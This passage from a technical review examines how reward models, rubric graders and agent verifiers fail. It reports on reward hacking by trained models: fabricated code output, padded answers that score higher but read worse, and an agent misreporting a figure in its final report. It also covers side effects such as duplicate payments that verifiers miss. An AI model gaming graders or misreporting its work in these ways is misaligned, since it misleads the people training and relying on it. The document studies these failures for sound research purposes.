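An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls, so the rare falls count as much as the common rises. A model that always answers "rising" gets an F1 of about 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.474.

Half of the 18 specialized evaluators that could work from a single view scored below that. GPT-6.1 Sol with pair queries had the best single-view score, 0.632. It predicted 36% of the falls, and a third of its predicted falls were real. RoboReward left its score unchanged on 73% of the steps, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register small changes. Most of the other specialized evaluators changed their scores too readily, and the median one predicted a fall in a quarter of the steps where the robot was making progress.

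How often the models catch a fall depends heavily on its cause. Of the 1,702 falls, 704 followed a drop or a failed release, 54 followed a placement in the wrong location, and most of the rest came at the end of a failed attempt. A model that predicted falls at random would catch each kind at its overall rate of predicting falls. Every general-purpose model beat its own overall rate by 10 to 36 percentage points after a drop or a failed release, but none beat it by more than 4 points after a wrong placement.

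A falling object looks like a setback under any instruction, but recognizing a wrong placement requires checking the destination against the instruction. In one recording, the robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion. Specialized evaluators did somewhat better, with Robometer beating Claude's overall rate by 19 points, but none caught more than half of the wrong placements. This fits a result from training, in which Robometer's scores led a robot to open the wrong drawer more often.

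Models did better when the robot undid its own work. In the book-shelving run, five of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted dropped to 0.05 or below when the shelf fell over, though two ended higher than before. Robometer detected 55% of such losses across the benchmark, and RoboReward detected none. But the benchmark has only 66 of these losses, all from seven runs, so the percentages could easily change with more data.

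Scores for whole runs were much more reliable. In 28 tasks where some runs got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random pick. Liang and colleagues also counted how many of 34 failed runs, in which the robot's motion had no effect or broke a constraint, scored at least as high as the median completed run of the same task. The share was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 72% for a specialized model called VLAC-8B. Robometer's 9% is an average over several tasks, so it doesn't show that the model is safe to train with, because errors on a single task can be enough to mislead a robot.

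An older measure makes many of these models look better than they are. Researchers often correlate score with elapsed time to check whether scores rise steadily through successful recordings. Liang and colleagues tested a control that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time, and it got a perfect 1.000. RoboReward got 0.81, but its F1 for falls was 0.07.

### When the camera misses the decisive moment

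Liang and colleagues measured the effect of a bad view by comparing each of 347 videos with partial or insufficient evidence to a sufficient view of the same run. Macro-F1 was lower on the worse view for 24 of 26 evaluators, and the largest drop was 0.129. Of the two exceptions, SOLE-R1 scored about the same on both views, and the other did badly on both.

The effect can be large. In the successful run where a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer, the front camera recorded every step, but the wrist camera missed the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. PRIMO-R1, a specialized model, gave 1.00 and 0.33.

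The 0.04 is the score of a robot that has done almost nothing, and a training algorithm would treat it that way, not as a sign of caution. No interface in the study let a model answer "I can't tell." The specialized evaluators return a number for every query, and the general-purpose models had to choose from the answers the prompt allowed.

Another 22 videos showed no evidence about the task. With pair queries, six of the seven general-purpose models answered "forward" on 55% to 99% of the steps. But the prompt told them to pick a direction even if the evidence was ambiguous, so these answers show only which way they guess. With sequence queries, the same models returned almost flat scores, which is sensible when the video shows nothing about the task. The test marked these scores as errors because the task was progressing out of view, and Liang and colleagues agree that such footage needs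 its own scoring rule. The benchmark therefore establishes that these interfaces can't report missing evidence, but not whether the models could recognize it if asked.

### What a second camera adds

Adding cameras usually helps a reward model judge recordings. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a reward model that accepts several views at once. They tested it on 180 recordings of a real robot stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 83.9% of the recordings correctly with one view and 92.8% with several. They attribute the difference to moments when something blocks one camera, such as a hand covering the block it is stacking.

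Liang and colleagues found gains for the same family of models on their own videos. With three cameras, Macro-F1 rose by between 0.072 and 0.101 for four versions of Robo-Dopamine, and SOLE-R1 gained 0.048 from a second camera. A poor main view combined with the other cameras beat a sufficient view alone, so these models recover information that the main camera misses. Some of Robo-Dopamine's gain may be an artefact of the single-view test. The model has three image slots built for different cameras, and the single-view test put the same picture in all three, which may have lowered the baseline score.

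On pair queries, GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 0.635 to 0.727 when it received three views together. A majority vote over its three separate answers produced only about half that gain. On sequence queries, however, the vote beat the joint input for all four general-purpose models in the comparison. Flora-Rewarder, which receives its views tiled into a single image, did not improve.

How a model combines the views therefore matters as much as how many there are. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyviewMeter* that, from some angles, a cube resting on another cube looks much like a cube standing behind it. Averaging the score from such a view with the score from a clear one only halves the error. In their simulated stacking task, an ordinary fine-tuned version of Robometer misjudged progress by 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging its scores from two cameras didn't improve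 this. A version that processed both images together had an error of 0.046. On a real robot, the joint version's error was about 21% lower than the error from averaging. The joint version also received the position and angle of each camera, so the improvement can't be attributed to the second image alone.

Even models that combine views well depend on which camera comes first. Liang and colleagues reran 18 sets of recordings with the same cameras but a different one in the primary slot. For all seven evaluators tested, this changed 10 to 49 percentage points more of the predicted directions than rerunning the identical input did. Results from testing a reward model with the front camera first may therefore not hold when it is deployed with the wrist camera first.

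### Details that are in the picture but not in the score

A reward model can give the wrong score even when the video clearly shows what happened. While training a real robot, Lee and colleagues looked at mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for reasoning about robots. When the robot was told to open a drawer, it missed the handle and slumped to one side with the drawer still shut, and the model gave it 5 out of 5. When the robot did open the drawer, the model gave it 2 out of 5. The model also gave a 5 when the robot was told to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

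Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe each video. It named the objects correctly, down to the label on a can of green beans in the background. But for the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling back, and for the opened drawer, its description stopped with the gripper about to grasp. A person would catch these mistakes at a glance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical story of a robot at work from partial visual evidence. Three selected examples can't show how often this happens, and a model's description of a video may not reflect how it arrived at a score.

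A gripper that is a millimetre out of line can ruin a grasp but hardly changes the picture. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, measured how often models miss fine detail. They showed each model two frames and asked which was closer to completing the task, so guessing would be right half the time. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time. Two methods designed to estimate progress, ROVER and ProgressLM, scored 72.1% and 61.0%. The average accuracy of earlier methods was 73% when the frames were more than seven seconds apart, but 56% when they were one to five seconds apart.

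These figures may slightly understate how well the reward models perform. When Sudhakar and colleagues pair a successful run with a failed one, they count the successful run as further along at every moment, including the first few, when the robot in the failed run may not have done anything wrong yet.

The same study shows that a model can learn this kind of detail. A fairly small open model reached 93.6% accuracy after fine-tuning on successes and failures of the policy it would judge. A version trained only on successes reached 88.6% overall, but its accuracy dropped by 26% on pairs that compared a success with a failure. Someone who saw only the overall figure could easily have thought the failures weren't needed.

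### Missed successes and credited failures

Lee and colleagues rank 22 models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one. Under this measure, giving 5 to a run that deserves 2 is as bad as giving 2 to a run that deserves 5, although the two mistakes have very different effects in training.

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 10. If the reward model misses half of the successes, it rewards five runs, all successful. Learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. If the model instead rewards every success and a tenth of the failures, it rewards 19 runs, nine of them failures. If those nine share a behaviour, such as the gripper hovering near the handle, training will make that behaviour more frequent.

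Experiments suggest that false positive rewards harm learning more than false negatives do. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at random and found that learning suffered sharply as false positives increased, but much less as false negatives increased. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that agents with false positive rewards did worse than an agent with no reward for following instructions, which is the extreme case of missing every success. *VLAW* (2026) used a reward model that answered "yes" too often when asked if a run had succeeded, so it accepted a run only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled runs, this threshold substantially reduced the number of false positives.

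Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest comparison in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, though they used language models doing arithmetic instead of robots. They started with a perfect answer checker and added specific errors. One version rejected correct answers written in a certain format. Models trained with it stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as models trained with the perfect checker. So missed successes can also affect behaviour when they follow a pattern. A robot whose camera misses everything inside a drawer might learn to favour placements in the open, which is harmless only if the instruction lets the robot choose where to put the object.

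Rewarding wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, nearly every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50, and improvement stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models opened with that word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving before they reached their potential. When the accepted word was "python", they wrote imitation Python code, made up its output, and ended up giving almost no correct answers.

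The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Performance could collapse even if the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them evenly on both sides caused only a plateau, despite making more errors.

A test on recorded video measures this same starting error rate. It can show that a reward model gives the maximum score to a shut drawer, but not whether a policy would learn to exploit that error, or whether doing so would be easier than opening the drawer. It can also miss errors that matter, because a policy in training produces behaviour that nobody has recorded yet. Recordings are more informative when they come from the policy the engineer is about to train, as in the test Luo and colleagues ran before training.

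## Language-model graders that score answers against a checklist

The reward pipeline for text discards a lot of information, even though a grader could in principle read every word of an answer. Engineers often remove parts of the answer before grading. The grader then gives a yes-or-no verdict on each checklist item, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a typical rubric from medical training data. It grades answers to a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The rubric has 32 criteria, and their weights add up to 233. Listing concrete warning signs is worth 10, not presenting a single diagnosis as certain is worth 9, stating that the pain followed an accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain is worth 7.

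Suppose a model reasons about this case and then writes a reply. If the pipeline removes the reasoning, the grader can't tell whether the model considered internal bleeding. Pipelines for mathematics often extract only the final answer, so the grader doesn't see the explanation either. A length limit cuts off the end of the reply, along with any correction or warning the model would have put there.

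The grader then checks the remaining text against each criterion. Anything that no criterion mentions should not affect the verdicts, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how well the answer meets a criterion. For example, an answer gets the same credit for listing warning signs whether they come first or last. One reply to an emergency in the same paper runs for 2,165 characters before it advises calling 911.

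Adding up the weights hides which criteria the answer met. An answer that omits the warning signs loses 10 points, but it can gain 15 by restating that there was an accident and mentioning whiplash.

### When only the final answer counts

Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which happens to be correct. If the reward depends only on the final answer, this trick gets the same reward as dividing both numbers by 16. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such rewards simple but brittle, because a correct solution can also fail if the model formats its answer differently. By contrast, a grading prompt in *$V_1$* (2026) lets the grader use the reasoning to decide whether the final answer is trustworthy, but forbids credit for the method.

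Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how much bad reasoning earns reward when only the final answer is scored. They sampled 1,000 solutions from a small open model and judged every step separately. Of the 388 solutions with a correct answer, half contained at least one wrong step. Across all 388, 18% of the steps were wrong but earned the same reward as the correct ones.

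When stronger models answer correctly, their solutions are less likely to contain a false step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step.

How training changes the unscored reasoning seems to depend on whether the model needs that reasoning to solve the task. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks with answer-only rewards. They measured how much the answer changed when they cut the reasoning short, and whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Tasks that scored well before training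 tended to score well afterwards, as one would expect if the reward didn't depend on the reasoning and the model kept reasoning as it had before. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, probably because the model couldn't solve those tasks without reasoning.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that answer-only training made models that reason about images more accurate but didn't raise the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning. The gain came from correct answers with inconsistent reasoning, which became much more common.

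### Putting the argument back into the reward

A proof often has no final answer to extract, so anyone who wants to train a model on proofs has to score the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to do this. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The grader had to list the problems in each proof and then give a score, and its own reward was

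1 − |its score − the experts' score|,

provided that it followed the required format.

This reward had the same weakness as the one it was meant to replace. It depended on the grader's final score but not on the problems the grader listed, so a grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and listing problems that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by that model's rating. The average quality of the grader's analyses, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores remained as accurate as before.

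A proof-writing model trained against the improved grader solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. Experts checked these proofs, so the gains weren't just an artefact of the grader.

Later work shows that this is still hard for graders. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking such proofs still relies mainly on experts. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models graded solutions that reached a valid answer through invalid reasoning. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of them, and OpenAI's much older o1 to 74.8%.

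Supplying the correct answer doesn't solve this problem. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in the physics solutions, with and without the answer key. With the key, the models flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions that reached a wrong answer, but no more of the flawed solutions that reached the right one. The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was the known correct one, and the share of these solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 points. A grader with an answer key can therefore act much like an extraction filter, even when it is given the whole argument.

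Scoring the reasoning against a rubric can also give the model a new way to exploit the reward. Xie and colleagues found that a summed rubric rewarded visible effort, such as rechecking a step. On problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, the trained model kept rewriting and rechecking its work in 48% of runs, often without finishing.

### Separating grader errors from gaps in the rubric

When a rubric score rises and the answers get worse, either the grader misapplied the rubric or the rubric left something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions, using a separate rubric for each question and limiting each answer to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward was

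R = [Σ w·g over desirable criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over undesirable criteria] / Σ |w|,

where w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. In their data every weight was positive, so the second sum was empty. A few positive criteria did ask for the absence of something, such as medically incorrect statements.

In each subject, they trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers but was not used in training. On the original model's medical answers, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, and the weak grader agreed on 83%.

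To measure grader error, the researchers calculated how much of the credit the model had newly gained in the previous 25 training steps was rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% without trending upward. The weak grader had wrongly passed only about 10% of the medical criteria before training, so its initial error rate was again a poor predictor of its errors during training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same increase.

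The mistakes were mostly ordinary reading errors. In 36% of them, a criterion had several requirements and the grader accepted an answer that met only some. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or an answer that matched only the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

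To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the original medical model with answers from the one trained against the strong grader. The three panel models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of 500 prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it. A grader that applied the rubric more accurately wouldn't have fixed this, because the disagreement came from what the rubric measured.

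The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows their average ratings on prompts like those used in training and on prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| Quality | Medical prompts, original | Medical prompts, trained | HealthBench, original | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
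| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged the model to keep adding content. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The model also met far more of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 26% to 60%, but the judges rated its answers as slightly less safe.

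The researchers say this evidence is correlational. They didn't train on a rubric with different weights or more penalties, and they ran each configuration only once. They describe the smaller losses on HealthBench as consistent with its more balanced rubrics, but the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain the smaller losses. A likelier reason is that the model's answers grew by only 1.7 times on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the other prompts.

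### Can judges without a rubric be trusted?

The "rubric-free" judges may simply have marked down long answers. They didn't see the question's own checklist, but Mahmoud and colleagues gave them other scoring instructions that make this more plausible. The judges had to rate conciseness, and to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so an answer twice as long could get a lower rating with the same proportion of false claims.

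*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that the choice of judge can reverse the conclusion about whether rubric training improved a model's answers. It compared answers from a small Qwen3 model before and after the training, using two judges that saw no rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's answer in 66% of the pairs where it reached a stable decision, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% for DeepSeek and 90% for GPT-5.6-luna. The trained model's science answers were more complete but also more repetitive, and the two judges weighed those qualities differently.

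The paper has better evidence for medicine, because it also scored the answers on criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench and that were not used in training. These criteria measure whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. Across three training runs, the model's average score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its average score on the held-out criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

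One user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question, including one against burying an emergency referral in verbose text.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still had to apply these criteria. It agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65), but does worse on complex responses. Scores also fell under two other graders, from 78.0 to 69.8 and from 33.7 to 14.4. It is therefore fairly certain that scores fall in medicine, though the size of the drop depends heavily on the grader.

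### Neglect or active decline?

If a rubric leaves out a quality, training might neglect it or sacrifice it for something the rubric rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this directly. Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Paraphrasing raised the reward by 1.1 points, so changes of about a point mean little.

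Recommending a needless high-risk test barely changed the reward (by 0.3), and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. But naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3, and adding unrequested substantive material raised it by 22.7.

The reward therefore actively discourages conciseness. The model scores higher by adding material, and each addition makes the answer longer and the important advice harder to find. The robot faces the same kind of trade-off when the vase stands in its direct path. With no KL penalty, the change came quickly. In a repeat of the experiment, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

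A model's answers can contain more errors without its error rate rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, for a given question, answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). If 5% of claims are false, a patient reading an answer with 20 claims meets one error on average, and a patient reading an answer with 60 meets three.

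The two papers disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the summing, which lets an answer offset a missed decision with easy points. The second paper's experiments support both explanations. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to earn credit, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion requiring the answer to stay in scope and suit the user raised it to 34.2. Each change recovered a little under a third of the loss, so the claim that the medical criteria are not to blame seems too strong.

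Length alone doesn't explain the loss either. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter, but they scored only 27.1. They were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so this test can't rule out length as part of the cause. But a model trained on a regrouped and rewritten rubric scored 36.8 with longer answers, which suggests that content matters too.

Even a quality that the rubric includes can decline. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on chat, science and medical prompts and sorted the rubric criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. In chat, the total rubric score kept rising while the score on the conciseness criteria steadily fell. They call this imbalance, because dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria outweighed the sparse ones. They distinguish it from absence, where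 a question's rubric has no criterion for a dimension. A typical rubric covered only two to five dimensions.

They tested the role of imbalance by comparing answers separately on each dimension and weighting all dimensions equally. The total rubric score rose about as fast as before, but late in training the model averaged 72.5 instead of 67.4 on a chat benchmark, and its answers stayed more concise. Their evidence for the role of absence is less direct. A model trained on a general preference score, with no rubric, averaged 77.1, but that benchmark also compares whole answers, which may favour this kind of training. The harm was also milder in chat than in medicine. The model trained on the ordinary rubric score lost some of its gains in chat but stayed above its starting score of 61.8.

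An unscored quality can even improve if it tends to accompany what the rubric rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied the same general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition, to answers in four subjects. Ordinary rubric training lowered the score on these criteria by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. The paper does not explain the improvement in writing, though it suggests that models trained on writing may work new material into a text instead of adding it at the end.

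## Graders of software and web agents that miss unrequested changes

Agents that work in software change computer systems by sending payments, editing records and modifying code. Graders rarely examine the whole system afterward. Some are programs that query the final database or run a set of tests. Others are language models that read screenshots, a log of the agent's actions, or the agent's own report.

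Each of these sources leaves something out. A database query covers only the tables and fields its author thought of, and a screenshot shows only what was on the screen at that moment. A log may record that the agent sent a command but not whether the command worked. The agent's report may be false. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that read about a 2.8% improvement in a research abstract and reported it as 6.2%.

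### One payment request too many

In the AppWorld benchmark, agents operate simulated everyday apps. In WorkArena, they fill in forms and order items on ServiceNow, a business platform. Both benchmarks use programmatic verifiers, and researchers have trained agents on both.

Abrich audited these verifiers by adapting mutation testing, in which programmers plant a fault in a working program to see whether their tests catch it. Abrich planted faults in correct runs to see whether the verifier would mark them as failed.

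The correct runs came from the benchmarks' reference solutions. Abrich made one edit by hand, such as dropping the last action, repeating it, or changing an amount, and replayed the edited run from a clean start. A separate check inspected the resulting data, and the benchmark's verifier graded the run. A pass counted as a confirmed false positive only if the separate check had found the planted error.

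The duplicated payment request, the earlier example of indifference, shows how this works. The task is to ask coworkers for their share of a work dinner if they haven't paid. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo owe $30 each (the names and amounts are invented). The correct run sends three requests, but the edited run sends Cleo's twice, so she gets an extra request and an extra notification.

AppWorld's tests for this task check the agent's answer, which tables changed, and whether the existing requests are intact. They also build a lookup table of the new requests, with one entry per person, and compare it with the shares owed. Cleo's second request goes into the entry she already has, so four requests produce the three entries the test requires, and no test counts the requests themselves.

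Abrich's separate check did count them. AppWorld keeps a counter for each database table that goes up whenever an app adds, changes or removes a row. The duplicate pushed the counters higher than the correct run had. This check is needed because repeating an action often does nothing, as when an agent likes a song a second time and the counters stay the same.

Abrich repeated the last action in 48 tasks, and the tests passed 39 of the edited runs. In 33 of those, the counters showed no additional change. Abrich left these unconfirmed because the counters don't compare the values themselves. The other 6 were confirmed false positives, from three variants of the dinner task and three variants of a task in which the agent adds songs to a queue. The queue test compares the songs as a set, so a song that appears twice counts once.

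The figure of 6 in 48 is a poor measure of how reliable the tests are. The 48 tasks come from only 16 templates, and repeating the last action added data in just five of those templates. The tests caught the duplicate in three of the five and missed it in two.

Abrich repaired the tests by adding one condition per template. The dinner test now required exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money, and the song queue had to grow by exactly the number of songs requested. The patched tests rejected all 6 duplicates and passed all 6 correct runs.

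They also passed 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of these, the agent had queued the right songs but had also started playing music without being asked. Counting the songs in the queue closes one gap in the frame condition but doesn't detect unrequested playback.

### A warning that disappears on submission

WorkArena's designers anticipated unrequested changes. When an agent submits a form, the verifier checks the requested fields in the saved record. A script in the web page watches the other fields and sets a flag if one of them changes. If the verifier finds the flag, it gives a reward of 0. But the flag is stored in the page, so it is lost when the agent submits the form and a new page loads.

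Abrich filled in one extra field per form and called the verifier once, after submission. The verifier passed all 36 edited runs, although the saved records contained the extra value every time. These runs covered 12 fields in two types of form, with three repetitions per field. The other 48 of the 84 scheduled comparisons gave no usable result, either because the form's serial number changed between runs or because the extra field was hidden or locked.

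The software that runs WorkArena can also call the verifier after every step, while the flag may still be there. Abrich tested this with the same 12 fields. The verifier caught the extra value whenever the run entered it first. When the run entered it last, the verifier caught it in all 4 drop-down menus but gave full reward for the other 8 fields, which were text boxes or links to other records.

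Abrich thinks the cause is timing. A drop-down menu registers a change as soon as someone picks an option, but a text box registers it only when the cursor leaves the box. If the text box is edited last, the cursor doesn't leave it until the submit button is clicked, and the new page erases the flag before the verifier can read it. A patched verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra value and passed all 12 correct ones. The fix needed no new rule because the pipeline had already collected the right evidence before losing it.

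Both verifiers handled ordinary mistakes well. Abrich planted omissions and wrong values in 261 runs, and the verifiers rejected 252. The other 9 were harmless, because the agent had skipped a field whose default was already the requested value. The verifiers also rejected all 118 runs in which the agent did the task with one detail changed, such as the amount or the recipient.

So these verifiers check that the requested changes were made much more reliably than they check that nothing else changed, at least for the errors Abrich planted. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' source code, so the difference partly reflects Abrich's choice of what to test. The audit also doesn't estimate how often the verifiers pass a bad run in normal use. In AppWorld, the only unrequested change Abrich tested was a repeated last action.

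### Would training make duplicates more common?

Abrich worked through the reward formulas of three published training methods that use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks, which includes the three dinner tasks. One method gives a reward of 1 if every test passes, another gives the fraction of tests passed, and the third adds a bonus for progress towards passing them all. Each reward depends only on the test results, so the duplicate doesn't change it. This also makes the duplicate hard to find for an engineer who searches for exploits by looking for higher scores.

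Agents sometimes repeat payment requests in unedited runs, and one cause is that they can't tell whether the first attempt worked. AppWorld's published results from 2024 include 249 runs that created a payment request. In 29 of them, the agent made the same call twice. All 29 failed, but only 9 failed a test that required exactly one new request.

These figures allow a rough guess about how training would affect repeated calls if the tests didn't count requests. If all 9 of those runs had then passed, the pass rate would be 31% for runs with a repeated call and 39% for all 249 runs. Under the exponential tilt, behaviour with below-average reward becomes rarer, so training would slightly reduce repeated calls even though the tests never penalized them. The estimate comes from old agents on different tasks, and Abrich didn't train a policy to test it. If a policy retried mostly when it was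 about to succeed, training would increase repeated calls instead.

### Which screenshots should a model read?

A programmatic verifier requires code written for each task. A language model can grade a much wider range of tasks from screenshots, but a long run produces dozens or hundreds of screenshots. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft and Browserbase compared their own grader, the Universal Verifier, with two established graders of web agents, WebVoyager and WebJudge.

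The table shows what each grader reads and how often it disagrees with people about whether the agent achieved the user's goal. The first percentage in each pair comes from 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, and the second comes from 106 runs labelled by outside annotators.

| Grader | Screenshots | Log of actions | Agent's final answer | Rubric | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
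|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | All, or the last 30 if there are too many | No | Yes | No | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebJudge | The most relevant to the task | Yes | No | No | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| Universal Verifier | The most relevant to each criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

A model that receives every screenshot must find a few decisive images among many irrelevant ones, which gets harder as runs get longer. Sending only the last few screenshots avoids that problem but omits earlier evidence. For instance, if an agent chooses the wrong delivery date on the tenth screen, the final confirmation page may not show the date.

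The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to write criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. The verifier then rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each.

One task was to find the best men's face wash according to a magazine and buy it on Amazon. A screenshot from the middle of the run scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria, while the last screenshot scored 10 for progress with the purchase. In another run, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier selected 10 screenshots to examine closely. It also scores the rubric twice, once without the screenshots and once with them, to expose claims that the images don't support.

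Selecting screenshots by criterion introduces a new way to miss unrequested changes. A screenshot that shows only an unrequested purchase isn't relevant to any criterion, so it will probably get a low rating for all of them. The rubric also can't list in advance everything that might go wrong. The Universal Verifier therefore makes a separate pass over the run to look for unrequested actions with material effects. In one run, the user had asked the agent to compare shipping options for a car part at two shops, and the agent also put the part in a shopping cart. The separate pass caught this, although no criterion covered it.

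The Universal Verifier passed very few failed runs, but it also failed nearly a third of the successful ones. Rosset and colleagues attribute its advantage to its design, not to the newer model it uses, GPT-5.2. This is only partly convincing. When WebVoyager and WebJudge also used GPT-5.2, they passed 10% and 7% of the failed runs in the first set, so most of the gap in false positives disappeared. But they also failed many more of the successful runs, 44% and 57%, and on the second set they still passed more than a quarter of the failed runs.

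The labels for the second set also need some care, because the outside annotators saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning before settling on them. Of the 34 verdicts they changed at this stage, 31 went from success to failure. Measured against their earlier, independent labels, the verifier passed only 5% of the failed runs but failed 62% of the successful ones. One annotator gave good reasons for changing some verdicts, such as a cheaper car visible in the search results that the agent had overlooked. But a detailed argument for failure can also persuade annotators who were right the first time.

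None of these percentages measures how well the graders catch side effects, which were rare in this kind of run. When the Universal Verifier diagnosed errors in runs from three web benchmarks, it found at most 2 side effects per 100 runs, compared with 40 to 108 false or unsupported claims. A grader that missed every side effect could therefore have almost the same false-positive rate as one that caught them all. (The true number of side effects may be higher, since this count includes only those that the verifier noticed.)

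### Runs that do the task and something else

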